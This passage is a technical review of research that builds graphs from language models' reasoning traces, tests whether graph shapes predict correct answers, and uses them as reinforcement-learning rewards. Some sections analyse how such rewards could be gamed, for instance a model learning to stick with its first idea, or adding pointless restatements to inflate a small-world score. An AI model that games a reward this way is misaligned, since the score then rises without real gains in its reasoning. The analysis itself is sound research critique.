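*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports much better agreement on math. When a different model extracted the graphs, edge agreement averaged around 0.9, both by F1 and by the share of all edges that appeared in both graphs. These graphs had the same nodes, so only the edges could differ. In the medical study, the models also chose the nodes, which may explain much of the disagreement there, although the difference in subject could also matter.

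Edges are even easier to extract from clean arguments. Ling and colleagues took 500 logic problems whose proofs list the premises of every line, and rewrote each proof as a numbered trace. Three versions of GPT-5.4 recovered the edges perfectly on most problems, and their F1 scores differed by only about 1%. Unlike the other tests, this one has an objectively correct answer. But the proofs contain no false starts or vague remarks, and all three models come from the same company.

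For CoT2Graph, an author, an outside participant and a Claude model each labelled 95 pairs of steps from three traces. Their majority vote matched Llama's label 85.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The two people agreed with each other on 84.2% of the pairs, so Llama did about as well as another person would have. The results on missing edges are more worrying. The majority saw a relation in 72 of the 76 pairs Llama had linked, but also in 3 of the 19 it had left unlinked. A trace of 62 steps has 1,891 pairs, so even a modest rate of misses could leave out many edges, and 19 pairs are too few to estimate that rate.

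Zhang and colleagues tested the judgments they made with their graphs but did not test the edges themselves. Excluding ties, human experts agreed with the automatic judge about which of two traces was better 90% of the time. This supports using the graphs for such comparisons, but the judge also read summaries and the original text, so it might have chosen well even when some edges were wrong. A reward calculated only from the edges could not use that other information to make up for wrong edges.

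I would trust these methods most on short derivations with clear steps. Extraction is least certain on long, wandering traces, which are the ones structural rewards are supposed to improve.

### The cost of extraction

Ling and colleagues extract a trace's edges with one model call, which is practical because their traces are short. Zhang and colleagues make about 30 calls per trace, each of about 1,000 tokens. Building graphs for about 180,000 traces took about 5.4 billion tokens and cost roughly one US cent per trace at the average price they paid. That is cheap for a dataset, but training with 16 attempts per question would take about 480 calls for each question.

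Checking every pair of steps becomes slow as traces grow. On traces averaging 62 steps, CoT2Graph took 2.28 minutes per trace on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and would take an estimated 0.12 minutes on a much faster H100. A trace of 456 steps, the average mentioned earlier, has 103,740 pairs to check.

Clustering hidden states avoids these calls, because the model has already computed them, but it requires access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of calls by building their graphs once and using them to train a separate model, which scores new traces directly from the text.

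## Do the shapes of reasoning graphs predict correct answers?

Several groups have used graphs of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer is correct. Their predictions are better than guessing, and usually a little better than predictions based only on the length of the reasoning trace. But the groups disagree about which shapes go with correct answers. Some find more loops and branches in better models, while others find more backtracking in traces that end in mistakes.

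### Classifiers trained on graphs

Wrong traces tend to be longer, so a classifier that uses the trees should be compared with one that uses only length. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison with five reasoning models and four sets of questions: competition maths, graduate-level science, programming, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. For each model and set they collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses, so guessing would score 50%. They classified the trees with a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly combines its information with that of its neighbours before the network makes one prediction for the whole graph. Depending on the model, the length classifier's average accuracy was between 67% and 72%, and the tree classifier's was between 71% and 77%.

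The trees gained 7 to 15 percentage points on MMLU-Pro but less than 2 on programming, where length alone already scored 76% to 85%. Some of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from differences between types of question. In another test, the trees distinguished maths traces from science traces 84% of the time, while length did no better than chance. If a model is worse at law than at biology, a tree that reveals the subject helps predict whether the answer is correct, even if it contains no information about the quality of the reasoning.

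Choosing between attempts at the same question avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each hard programming problem and picked the one whose tree scored best. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this got 61.5% of problems right, compared with 56.9% for picking the shortest attempt. With QwQ-32B, the figures were 52.6% and 47.4%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 65 and 57 problems, which would make each lead only three problems.

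CoT2Graph did slightly better than these trees on graduate-level science questions, by 1.8 to 2.5 points across three models. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* also tested, for one 7-billion-parameter model, which parts of the graph were responsible:

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple graph statistics (size, density, number of links per node) | 60.5% |
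| Length of the trace | 65.9% |
| The graph without edge types | 66.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' trees | 68.2% |
| Averaged features of nodes and edges, ignoring what connects to what | 68.4% |
| The full graph | 70.5% |

The full graph's lead over the trees is about two traces in each test set of 100, and both scores varied by two or three points between test sets. The third row matters more for structural rewards because it shows that without edge types, the graph predicts correctness no better than length does, even though it keeps every connection and its strength. A language model assigned those types by reading the text, so much of CoT2Graph's advantage comes from that model's judgments about meaning, which a reward based only on shape would lose.

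CoT2Graph was more useful for choosing among attempts. Given five attempts at each of 180 MMLU-Pro questions, it chose a correct answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average attempt and 50.8% for a reward model that read the text. Adding the model's own uncertainty raised CoT2Graph's result to 56.1%.

A different group from the one that built the DAGs measured a more abstract feature, the persistence of loops, in *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They sampled several attempts at a question, merged steps that meant the same thing, and placed the steps in a space where similar ones are close together. They then linked steps within a certain distance of each other and gradually increased that distance. As the distance grows, loops appear and later fill in, and a loop's persistence is the range of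 distances over which it survives. Across eight benchmarks, persistence had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that a randomly chosen right case had higher persistence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time. On individual benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78.

But persistence depends on more than the graph's shape. The distance used to compute it gives similarity of meaning a weight of 0.6, position in the graph 0.3, and the model's confidence 0.1. A lasting loop may also partly reflect agreement between the attempts, which is more likely on easy questions.

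### Cycles, diameter and small worlds

Minegishi and colleagues compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek made it from. On three sets of maths problems, the reasoning model's graphs contained cycles (returns to an earlier cluster of similar steps) more often, with about five returns to the most revisited cluster. Its graphs also had larger diameters, which Minegishi and colleagues interpret as broader exploration.

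The third measure was the small-world index, which is high when a graph has tightly linked local groups but still has short routes between distant nodes:

S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

C is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that link to each other, averaged over all nodes, and L is the average shortest distance between two nodes. C_rand and L_rand are the values expected in a random graph with the same number of nodes and links per node. In the pens cluster graph, the other clusters link only to division and not to each other, so C and S are both 0. The reasoning model's index was about six times the base model's, and small-worldness has since become the basis of a training reward.

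All three differences could come largely from length, because reasoning models write much longer traces and the main comparisons don't hold length constant. If each step fell at random into one of the 200 clusters, a trace of 17 steps would have about an even chance of revisiting a cluster, and a trace of 60 steps would almost certainly do so. A longer trace also has more chances to reach a distant cluster, which increases the diameter. It can also raise the small-world index by adding nodes. C_rand equals K/(N − 1), where N is the number of nodes and K the average number of links per node, so doubling the nodes while C and K stay the same roughly doubles C/C_rand.

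Minegishi and colleagues also compared four sizes of the reasoning model on AIME 2024. The largest was the most accurate, and its graphs had the largest diameters and the most returns. But every graph from the 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle, while some from the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model did not. The 14-billion-parameter model tended to switch languages and repeat itself, which also creates cycles.

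The last comparison changed the training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's reasoning graphs had larger diameters after fine-tuning on an improved set of 1,000 examples than on the original set. The model also solved more AIME 2024 problems, 17 out of 30 (56.7%) compared with 15 (50.0%). However, better examples could have increased both accuracy and diameter without either affecting the other.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, also found that richer graphs accompanied higher accuracy. They gave three models graduate-level science questions with no worked examples, concise examples or long ones. They measured each graph's density (the share of possible edges it contains), branching ratio (the share of steps with more than one outgoing edge) and convergence ratio (the share with more than one incoming edge). Each measure had a correlation of about 0.68 with accuracy.

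However, each correlation comes from nine averages, one for each combination of model and prompt, so it doesn't show whether an individual trace with more branches is more likely to be right. With nine points, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to pass the usual significance test, and these barely pass. The number of steps can't explain the pattern by itself, because with long examples Qwen3-32B's branching ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.28 but its average number of steps only from 19 to 18. The examples may, however, have reduced accuracy in some other way and made the graphs simpler as a side effect.

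CoT2Graph's results on merging suggest the opposite. An analysis of its classifier found that predictions of a wrong answer relied more on steps in the middle of the trace where many lines of thought came together, while predictions of a right answer relied more on early planning steps.

### The failed-step fraction

Feng, Kempe and colleagues made the most careful comparison in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of marked steps divided by the total. The pens trace abandons steps 2 and 3, so its fraction is 2/7, or about 0.29. If Claude had treated those two steps as one, the fraction would have been 1/6, or about 0.17.

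"Failed" here means abandoned, which is different from wrong, so a mistake that the model never noticed wouldn't count.

Feng and colleagues tested ten models on 300 competition maths questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 attempts at each question. They subtracted each question's average from both the failed-step fraction and the correctness score before correlating them. This rules out a correlation that arises only because hard questions produce both messy traces and wrong answers. Attempts with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right for all ten models, on both maths and science. The relation was most consistent on hard maths questions.

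Two simpler measures were less reliable. For most models, shorter traces were more often right, and so were traces with a lower review ratio, the share of the text that checks, restates or goes back over earlier material. Claude 3.7 was an exception in maths, where its right answers contained more review. The other graph measures correlated with correctness more weakly than the failed-step fraction did, and mostly only in maths.

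Feng and colleagues then used the fraction to choose between 64 attempts at each question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, picking the attempt with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick, and it helped every model on the science questions too. Length and review ratio usually gave smaller gains. These results show that the fraction is a useful predictor. Feng and colleagues call them causal evidence, but a correlation alone could explain them, because the procedure chooses between finished attempts without changing them.

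### Experiments that change the reasoning

In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues intervened by editing wrong traces, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace off just after an abandoned branch, then had the model continue it eight times with the branch intact, eight times with the branch deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

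| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a branch helped in all four cases, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to mislead the model after it has backtracked. That's plausible, but all these traces had ended in a wrong answer, so restarting from almost any earlier point might help by giving the model another chance before it went wrong. Deleting equally long stretches of successful reasoning would have tested this. It would also help to test deleting abandoned branches from traces that ended correctly, since some failed attempts presumably rule out a bad method.

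Another kind of intervention tells the model what order to reason in. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) studied 192,000 traces from 18 models and recorded how kinds of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or checking a result, followed one another. The resulting transition graph shows how the reasoning is organised but not which statement supports which. Models most often started building a solution before they had described the problem. When models and people reasoned successfully, they first identified the problem's relevant features and constraints.

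The researchers turned the successful patterns into instructions. For a dilemma, they told the model to identify the competing positions, then generate possible resolutions, then work out where each would lead. The instructions raised the strongest models' scores by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, but lowered weaker models' accuracy. The instructions also include advice on what to think about, so the gains may not come from the order of the steps alone.

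### Why more loops can go with both right and wrong answers

Most of the disagreement arises because the papers make different comparisons, so both findings could be true. Minegishi and colleagues compare one model with another, while Feng and colleagues compare attempts by the same model at the same question. Suppose a base model never backtracks and gets 20% of a set of questions right, while a reasoning model often backtracks and gets 60% right. The model that backtracks more is more accurate. But the reasoning model may backtrack most when an attempt is going badly, so for any one question, its attempts with the least backtracking would be right more often.

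Comparisons between models don't consistently favour backtracking either. Feng and colleagues compared the averages of their ten models and found no pattern that held throughout. The clearest tendency was for models with a lower failed-step fraction to be more accurate, especially on science.

Minegishi and colleagues also found more graphs with cycles on AIME than on easier school problems. A reasoning model can therefore have more cycles than its base model because it reasons better, but it can also have more cycles on some questions because they are harder. A study that mixes easy and hard questions may mostly be measuring difficulty.

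The two groups also measure different things. A cycle in a cluster graph means that the model repeated a similar kind of step, which it may do while making steady progress, so a trace can easily have many cycles and few abandoned steps. If the pens trace had no failed attempt, its failed-step fraction would fall from 2/7 to 0, but its cluster graph would still have a cycle because the check returns to division.

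Comparisons between attempts at the same question matter most for training, because GRPO also compares one model's attempts at the same question. In these comparisons, the evidence suggests that attempts with fewer abandoned steps are more likely to be correct. Minegishi and colleagues compared different models, so their results don't show that attempts with more cycles are more likely to be correct than other attempts at the same question.

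### Why a predictor can be a bad reward

Even a measure that predicts which answers to the same question are correct may not work as a reward. When a model reasons poorly about a question, it may both abandon more attempts and be more likely to answer wrongly. Training it to abandon fewer attempts could then succeed without improving its reasoning.

The pens problem shows how this could go wrong. In the earlier example of four attempts, three multiplied 0.67 by 42 and answered 28.14. They never dropped the bad method, so their failed-step fraction is 0. If the one correct attempt is the seven-step trace, its fraction is 2/7. With a reward of 1 minus the fraction, the correct attempt scores 0.71 and the others score 1. GRPO then gives the correct attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones 0.58 each. These signs are the reverse of those the outcome reward gave. Feng and colleagues' results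 suggest such cases are a minority, but a model trained on this reward could make them more common by learning to stick with its first idea.

Training also pushes a measure towards its extremes, where it may no longer predict accuracy. Shorter traces and less review normally went with right answers. But when Feng and colleagues repeated their selection test on other competition maths questions, choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced the accuracy of Qwen models to zero. They suspect that these questions were in Qwen's training data, which may be right, but both measures still failed when selection took them to the extreme.

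Jiang and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. In some well-structured traces, the model misread the problem or made a calculation error, while in some badly structured ones it reached the right answer by guessing, trying every possibility or correcting itself very late. A reward based only on structure would favour the well-structured traces despite their errors.

Training also changes the model whose traces a graph classifier has to classify, which is a problem because CoT2Graph's classifier transferred poorly between some models. When it was trained on traces from a distilled DeepSeek model and tested on traces from MiMo-7B-RL, its F1 score averaged over right and wrong answers was 50.0%, about what guessing would give. Even a classifier trained on MiMo's own traces scored only 51.5%.

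## How are models rewarded for graphs they write themselves?

When a model writes its own graph, a structural reward avoids the work and errors of extracting one from text. The designer still has to decide which graph shapes to reward and how to keep a tidy graph from counting for more than a right answer. The methods below all use the structural score alongside an outcome reward, which checks the answer.

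### The Graph Reasoning Paradigm

Liu and colleagues have the model put every part of its reasoning under one of seven labels. The pens trace needs the first four:

- known, for facts and goals in the question (step 1);
- generate, for a move forward from one earlier step (steps 2, 4 and 7);
- aggregate, for a conclusion that combines several earlier steps (step 5);
- reflect, for a look back at an earlier step (steps 3 and 6);
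- refine, for an improved version of a step that makes no real progress;
- reverse, for planning backwards from the goal;
- associate, for an analogy with a similar problem.

Each label holds one or more nodes, and each node has an identifier, a list of parents and its content. Nodes under the same label are parallel, so none can be the parent of another. In one example, the model has to add up all the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It derives a formula for the base, tries seven possible quotients in parallel, one per node, and finds that two give valid bases, 21 and 49. An aggregate node with all seven as parents then gives the answer, 70.

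Models don't normally write their reasoning as graphs, so Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples. Qwen3-Max-Preview, a large model, solved the problems in ordinary text. Qwen3-Max translated the correct solutions into graphs and checked whether each node suited its label and followed sensibly from its parents. If a graph failed, Qwen3-Max tried again with a list of the faults. This gave about 40,300 graphs for maths problems and 12,000 for programming. The training data also included some plain-text traces that Qwen3-Max couldn't convert.

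The training examples are therefore inferred graphs. The fine-tuned model declares its own edges, but it has learned to declare the kind Qwen3-Max would have drawn.

### The five rewards

Reinforcement learning comes next. Each of the five structural rewards lies between 0 and 1.

The format reward averages three shares:

R_format = (R_density + R_parents + R_parallel) / 3

R_density is the share of aggregate and refine labels that hold exactly one node. R_parents is the share of known, aggregate and refine nodes with the right number of parents. A known node should have none, an aggregate node at least two and a refine node one. R_parallel is the share of labels in which no node is another's parent. With the labels above, the pens trace passes every test and scores 1.

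The connectivity reward is

R_conn = 1/n

where n is the number of connected components. The pens graph scores 1, but would score 1/2 if the model had declared no parent for step 2.

The third reward concerns the effective subgraph, which contains every node on some path from the start to the answer:

R_eff = tokens in the effective subgraph / tokens in all nodes

In the pens trace, these nodes are 1, 4, 5 and 7. If we count words and symbols instead of tokens, they make up 29 of 55, or 0.53.

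The reachability reward, R_reach, is 1 if any path leads from the start to the answer and 0 otherwise. The pens trace scores 1.

The last reward searches backwards from the answer:

R_rev = nodes that are the answer or have a path to it / all nodes

This is the simple reward from earlier, so the pens trace scores 4/7, or 0.57. The search starts from the node containing the model's own answer, so the score is the same when that answer is wrong, although Liu and colleagues describe the reward as using the known answer.

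The total reward is a weighted sum whose weights add to 1. With equal weights, the pens trace gets 0.82. The last three rewards overlap a lot because they all depend on paths to the answer. In the pens graph, R_eff and R_rev are based on the same four nodes and differ only in whether a long node counts for more.

As in the pens trace, the check in the number-base example lowers the score. It isn't a parent of the final sum, so R_rev is 17/18. The five rejected quotients count as useful because the model listed them as parents of the answer. That seems fair, since the sum is only right if no other base works. But the score for exploring and rejecting an option depends on how the model declares the edges.

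### Stratified clipping

Liu and colleagues combine structure and correctness with a rule they call stratified clipping. It divides the attempts at a question into right and wrong ones and compares structural scores only within each group. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, s an attempt's structural score, and s̄ the average structural score in its own group. The advantages are

A = (1 − p) + max(0, s − s̄) for a right answer

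A = −p + min(0, s − s̄) for a wrong answer

So a better-than-average structure increases the advantage of a right answer, and a worse-than-average structure makes the advantage of a wrong answer more negative. Otherwise, structure doesn't change the advantage.

Suppose the model tries the pens problem four times and gets it right twice, so p is 0.5. The first three structural scores below come from weighting the five rewards equally, and the fourth is assumed.

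| Attempt | Answer | Structural score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven-step trace | 28 | 0.82 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |
| Counts packs at once, no check | 28 | 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59 |
| Multiplies 0.67 by 42 | 28.14 | 1.00 | −0.50 + 0 = −0.50 |
| Hits a dead end, then miscalculates | 26 | 0.60 | −0.50 − 0.20 = −0.70 |

The right answers have an average structural score of 0.91. The seven-step trace is 0.09 below this, but clipping removes the penalty. The wrong answers average 0.80, and clipping removes the 0.20 bonus that the third attempt would have earned. A reward based only on structure would have scored the second and third attempts equally.

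Adding the structural score to the outcome reward can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose only the seven-step trace is right, the tidy wrong attempt again scores 1.00 for structure, and two other wrong attempts score 0.50 each. The totals are 1.82, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50, which average about 0.96. The tidy wrong attempt is slightly above average, so ordinary GRPO would make it more likely. Stratified clipping gives it an advantage of −0.25, which would make it less likely.

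Stratified clipping also provides a training signal when every attempt at a question is right, which an outcome reward alone does not. Attempts with above-average structure get a positive advantage and the others get zero, so training on these questions reinforces only structure. When every attempt is wrong, the rule penalises those with below-average structure and reinforces none.

Unlike standard GRPO, the formulas don't divide by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.01 in structure stays at 0.01. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trains models to split their reasoning into parallel threads, with a small bonus for saving time, and reports that dividing by the standard deviation taught them to trade accuracy for speed. When all the attempts at a question were right, subtracting the average removed the correctness reward, and the division then enlarged the bonus to the size of a full reward.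 Subtracting the average without dividing kept the bonus small.

### Results for the 4B and 8B models

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters and little training beyond predicting text. The table gives accuracy in percent before any further training, after fine-tuning on graphs, and after reinforcement learning. The first five rows are maths benchmarks, ranging from school to competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of hard programming problems.

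| Benchmark | 4B base | 4B fine-tuned | 4B after RL | 8B base | 8B fine-tuned | 8B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 82.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 87.7 | 95.4 |
| MATH500 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 19.2 | 63.3 | 71.4 | 38.1 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.3 | 18.7 | 24.1 | 7.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.1 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 29.8 | 53.9 | 56.1 |

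Most of the gains came before any structural reward. The 8B model's average score on the five maths benchmarks rose from 38% to 64% with fine-tuning, then to 71% with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a much stronger model would probably have helped a lot whatever format the solutions were in. Across five programming benchmarks, reinforcement learning added less than two points on average for either model.

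Even the gain from reinforcement learning isn't all due to structure, because that stage rewarded correct answers too. With plain GRPO instead, the 8B model still reached 88.8% on MATH500, compared with 91.2% for the full method.

Liu and colleagues also compare their 8B model with Qwen3-8B, the version that Qwen trained to reason. The two perform about equally on programming, with their model scoring 56.1% on LiveCodeBench and Qwen3-8B scoring 57.3%. That is impressive for a much smaller training effort, although the training relied on solutions from Qwen's largest model.

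### Shorter nodes in GoT-R1

GoT-R1, the method of Li and colleagues, puts more emphasis on brevity. The model writes its graph in Mermaid, a simple text notation for diagrams, with a few words or one calculation per node. In one example, Carly has seven starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14. The ordinary reasoning model writes several sentences about whether a seastar is a starfish. GoT-R1 writes one node for 7 × 5 = 35 and another for the 14 arms, then connects both to a third that adds them.

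Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 15,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 cut ordinary traces into short nodes, and GPT-5.1 chose the smallest set of earlier nodes that each one needed. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

R = 0.1 R_task + 0.1 R_graph + 0.1 R_format − 0.05 P_length

R_task rewards the answer and, on complex tasks, can also reward intermediate steps. R_format checks for the markers around the reasoning, and P_length grows with the length of the response. R_graph has three parts, which Li and colleagues describe without formulas. A program must be able to parse the graph. The graph should have a moderate number of nodes and edges, so that the model doesn't connect everything to everything. It should also branch or refer back to earlier steps, so that it doesn't become a single chain.

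The third part conflicts with the rewards of Liu and colleagues. In the pens graph, the edge 1→2 starts a dead end, which lowers two of their five scores. In GoT-R1, the same edge counts as a branch and could raise the score. Neither preference is obviously right, because some problems need several facts at once, while others have a natural solution in which each step uses only the previous one.

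GoT-R1 uses ordinary GRPO without stratified clipping, and it weights the task and the graph equally. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with a perfect graph earns as much as a right answer with a useless one. The paper describes the length penalty, P_length, as the number of tokens. A 345-token response would then lose about 17 points, while a right answer earns 0.1, so the training code presumably scales the length.

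On GSM8K, the trained models were slightly more accurate than the Qwen3 models they started from, and wrote much less:

| Model size | Qwen3 accuracy | GoT-R1 accuracy | Qwen3 tokens per question | GoT-R1 tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 93.78% | 95.07% | 1,396 | 392 |
| 8B | 94.62% | 96.74% | 1,445 | 345 |
| 14B | 96.59% | 97.19% | 1,114 | 355 |

The 4B model needed about 632,000 tokens for the whole test, under 2% of what tree of thoughts used with the same starting model.

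The drop in response length is more striking than the gain in accuracy, and may explain part of it. Li and colleagues cut responses off at a fixed limit, which the original 8B model hit on 17 of the 1,319 questions and GoT-R1 never hit. Those 17 questions are worth 1.3 points, more than half of the 8B model's 2.1-point gain. Accuracy rose much more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The 4B model's score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the graph helping the model cross-check facts, but fine-tuning on examples from stronger models could also have caused the improvement.

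### Rewards for evidence and speed

Declared graphs can also suit a particular task. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train models to check claims against several documents. The model lists pieces of evidence, then the conclusions it draws from them, and may add a conclusion only when all its parents are already in the graph. The structural reward is

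R_s = γ tanh((evidence nodes − inferred nodes) / δ)

where γ sets the size of the reward and δ sets how quickly it levels off. An earlier test had shown higher accuracy when evidence outnumbered inferences, and lower accuracy when the reasoning was too short or too long. Bu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for leaving a preferred range of lengths, as well as a large reward for the right verdict. The structural term only counts nodes. With four pieces of evidence and two inferences, the difference is 2, and splitting one inference into two clearer ones would cut it to 1.

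*Parason* (2026) rewards parallel work. Its reward depends mainly on correctness, with a penalty for the number of tokens on the critical path, the longest series of steps that have to run one after another. It also gives bonuses for dividing a problem into subtasks and for trying alternatives side by side. If a model tried the price per pen, a dead end, while it counted packs, the attempt would still use computation but might not delay the answer. Such a dead end is penalised much less than under the rewards of Liu and colleagues.

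### Graphs that a program can execute

None of the structural scores above can detect a wrong calculation. In the executable graphs that Senatorov and colleagues introduced in October 2026, a program does the calculations. A constant holds a number from the problem, and an operation names a calculation and its input nodes. For the pens problem, the model could write the constants 42, 6 and 4, an operation that divides 42 by 6, and another that multiplies the result by 4. The program then computes 7 and 28 and takes the value of the last node as the answer.

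Executing the graph prevents arithmetic slips like 7 × 4 = 26 and ensures that the answer comes from the declared steps. The steps may still not make sense, so training also needs an answer key. A valid graph earns 2 points for its format. A correct result earns 3 more, a result within 10% of the correct answer earns 1, and one within 20% earns 0.5. A graph that runs but gives a worse result loses 0.5. The model also gets a point for each constant or computed value that appears in a reference graph. GPT-4o wrote the reference graphs, and Senatorov and colleagues kept those that gave the right answer when executed.

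The next table applies these rules to three graphs, with the first as the reference.

| Calculation | Result | Format | Correctness | Matching values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (42 / 6) × 4 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| (4 / 6) × 42 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| (42 / 6) + 4 | 11 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

All three have the same shape, in which one operation combines two constants and another combines the result with a third constant. A reward based on shape alone would therefore be the same for all three, but execution shows that the third is wrong. The second uses the price per pen, an approach the original trace abandoned. It works here because the program doesn't round 4/6 to 0.67, but it loses a point for differing from the reference.

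A correct result doesn't prove that the method was right. For example, 4 × 6 + 4 is also 28, but it multiplies pounds by pens and has nothing to do with the question. The reward for matching values gives such a graph a lower score, but it also lowers the scores of valid alternatives. This reward has no upper limit, so on a problem with ten or more different values it can exceed the 3 points for a correct answer.

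Checking the content matters because content errors caused most of the models' failures on GSM8k+, a version of GSM8K with altered rules of arithmetic. Wrong operations or formulas caused 72% to 87% of failures, depending on the model. Invalid graphs caused 2% to 7%, and unused nodes, which a structural score could have detected, caused 9% to 20%.

Logical proofs contain nothing to calculate, so Senatorov and colleagues compare the graph with a reference proof. One reward uses the F1 score for the facts that the model chose, and another uses the F1 score for the edges. This rewards the graph's shape only for resembling a proof already known to be correct, and it requires far more labelled data than the rewards of Liu and colleagues.

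Senatorov and colleagues tested four small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Adding the rewards to fine-tuning on graphs raised average accuracy on all five datasets. The largest gains were on ProofWriter, from 48% to 61%, and on iGSM, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems, from 47% to 59%. Ordinary GRPO with free-form reasoning scored 32% on iGSM, and with Qwen3-4B it used 1,423 tokens per problem, compared with 233 for the graphs. But the free-form models were not fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so this comparison favours the graphs. Free-form fine-tuning without reinforcement learning reached 49% on iGSM.

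On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the result was reversed, with free-form GRPO averaging 61% and the graphs 19%. Senatorov and colleagues found signs that many of these problems were in the models' training data, and suggest that free-form reasoning benefits more from memorised solutions. The graph format probably matters too. GPT-4o's instructions for the reference graphs allowed six operations, from addition to remainders. Most of the work in a competition problem is deciding which calculation to do, and a list of constants and operations gives the model nowhere to write that reasoning.

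## How are models rewarded for graphs inferred from ordinary text?

If a separate program builds the graph, the model can reason in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues score only the graph's shape, without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues use graphs to teach a second model which correct traces are better reasoned, and add that model's score to an outcome reward. A method from October 2026 tracks which of a task's required results have been established, broken or repaired.

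### SARL and the small-world reward

Much like the method of Minegishi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' SARL clusters similar steps and links clusters that follow one another, but it builds a new graph for each response. It treats every line of the model's thinking as a step and uses a small embedding model to find steps with similar meanings. For maths, it uses K-means to sort the M steps into about √M clusters. For open-ended tasks, it uses HDBSCAN, which sets the number of clusters automatically. Edges have no direction, and repeated transitions count once.

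The reward is

SR = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C is the clustering from the small-world index, except that it leaves out nodes with fewer than two neighbours. L is the average distance from the same index, counted in edges. Wang and colleagues chose this formula over the usual small-world index because that index has no upper limit and requires a comparison with a random graph, which could make training unstable.

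Their example compares a chain of three nodes with a graph of four nodes and six edges. In the chain, only the middle node has two neighbours, and they aren't linked, so C is 0. The three distances are 1, 1 and 2, so L is 4/3 and the score is 3/7, or 0.43. In the other graph, the six edges link every pair of nodes, so C and L are both 1 and the score is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.0.

A graph that links every node to every other node gets the highest possible score, 1.0. By the usual index, however, such a graph has no small-world structure. Its index value is only 1, because a random graph with all possible links is identical to it.

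A disordered trace can also score well. Suppose a trace has 100 steps in ten clusters of ten. If the model works through one cluster at a time, the graph is a chain of ten nodes and scores 0.21. If the same 100 steps come in random order, there are about 90 transitions between clusters and only 45 pairs of clusters, so about 87% of the pairs end up linked and the score is about 0.90.

The pens trace shows this on a small scale. It has seven steps, so √M rounds to three and the steps are grouped into three clusters. Suppose these are statements (steps 1 and 7), calculations (2, 4, 5 and 6) and doubt (3). The model always passes through a calculation between a statement and a doubt, so the graph is a three-node chain and scores 0.43. If the model restated the question after dropping the first attempt, it would add the missing edge between doubt and statements and raise the score to 1.0, although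 the restatement would contribute nothing to the solution.

### SARL's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 1,000 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on four maths benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. They compared SARL with an outcome reward and two other methods that need no answer key. TTRL samples several answers and treats the most common one as correct. EMPO rewards the model for answers that agree in meaning.

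| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 5,737 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 71.7% | 4,034 |
| GRPO with EMPO | 71.5% | 4,185 |
| GRPO with TTRL | 71.1% | 4,154 |
| GRPO with SARL | 72.2% | 4,588 |
| PPO with an outcome reward | 70.2% | 4,707 |
| PPO with SARL | 70.4% | 5,076 |

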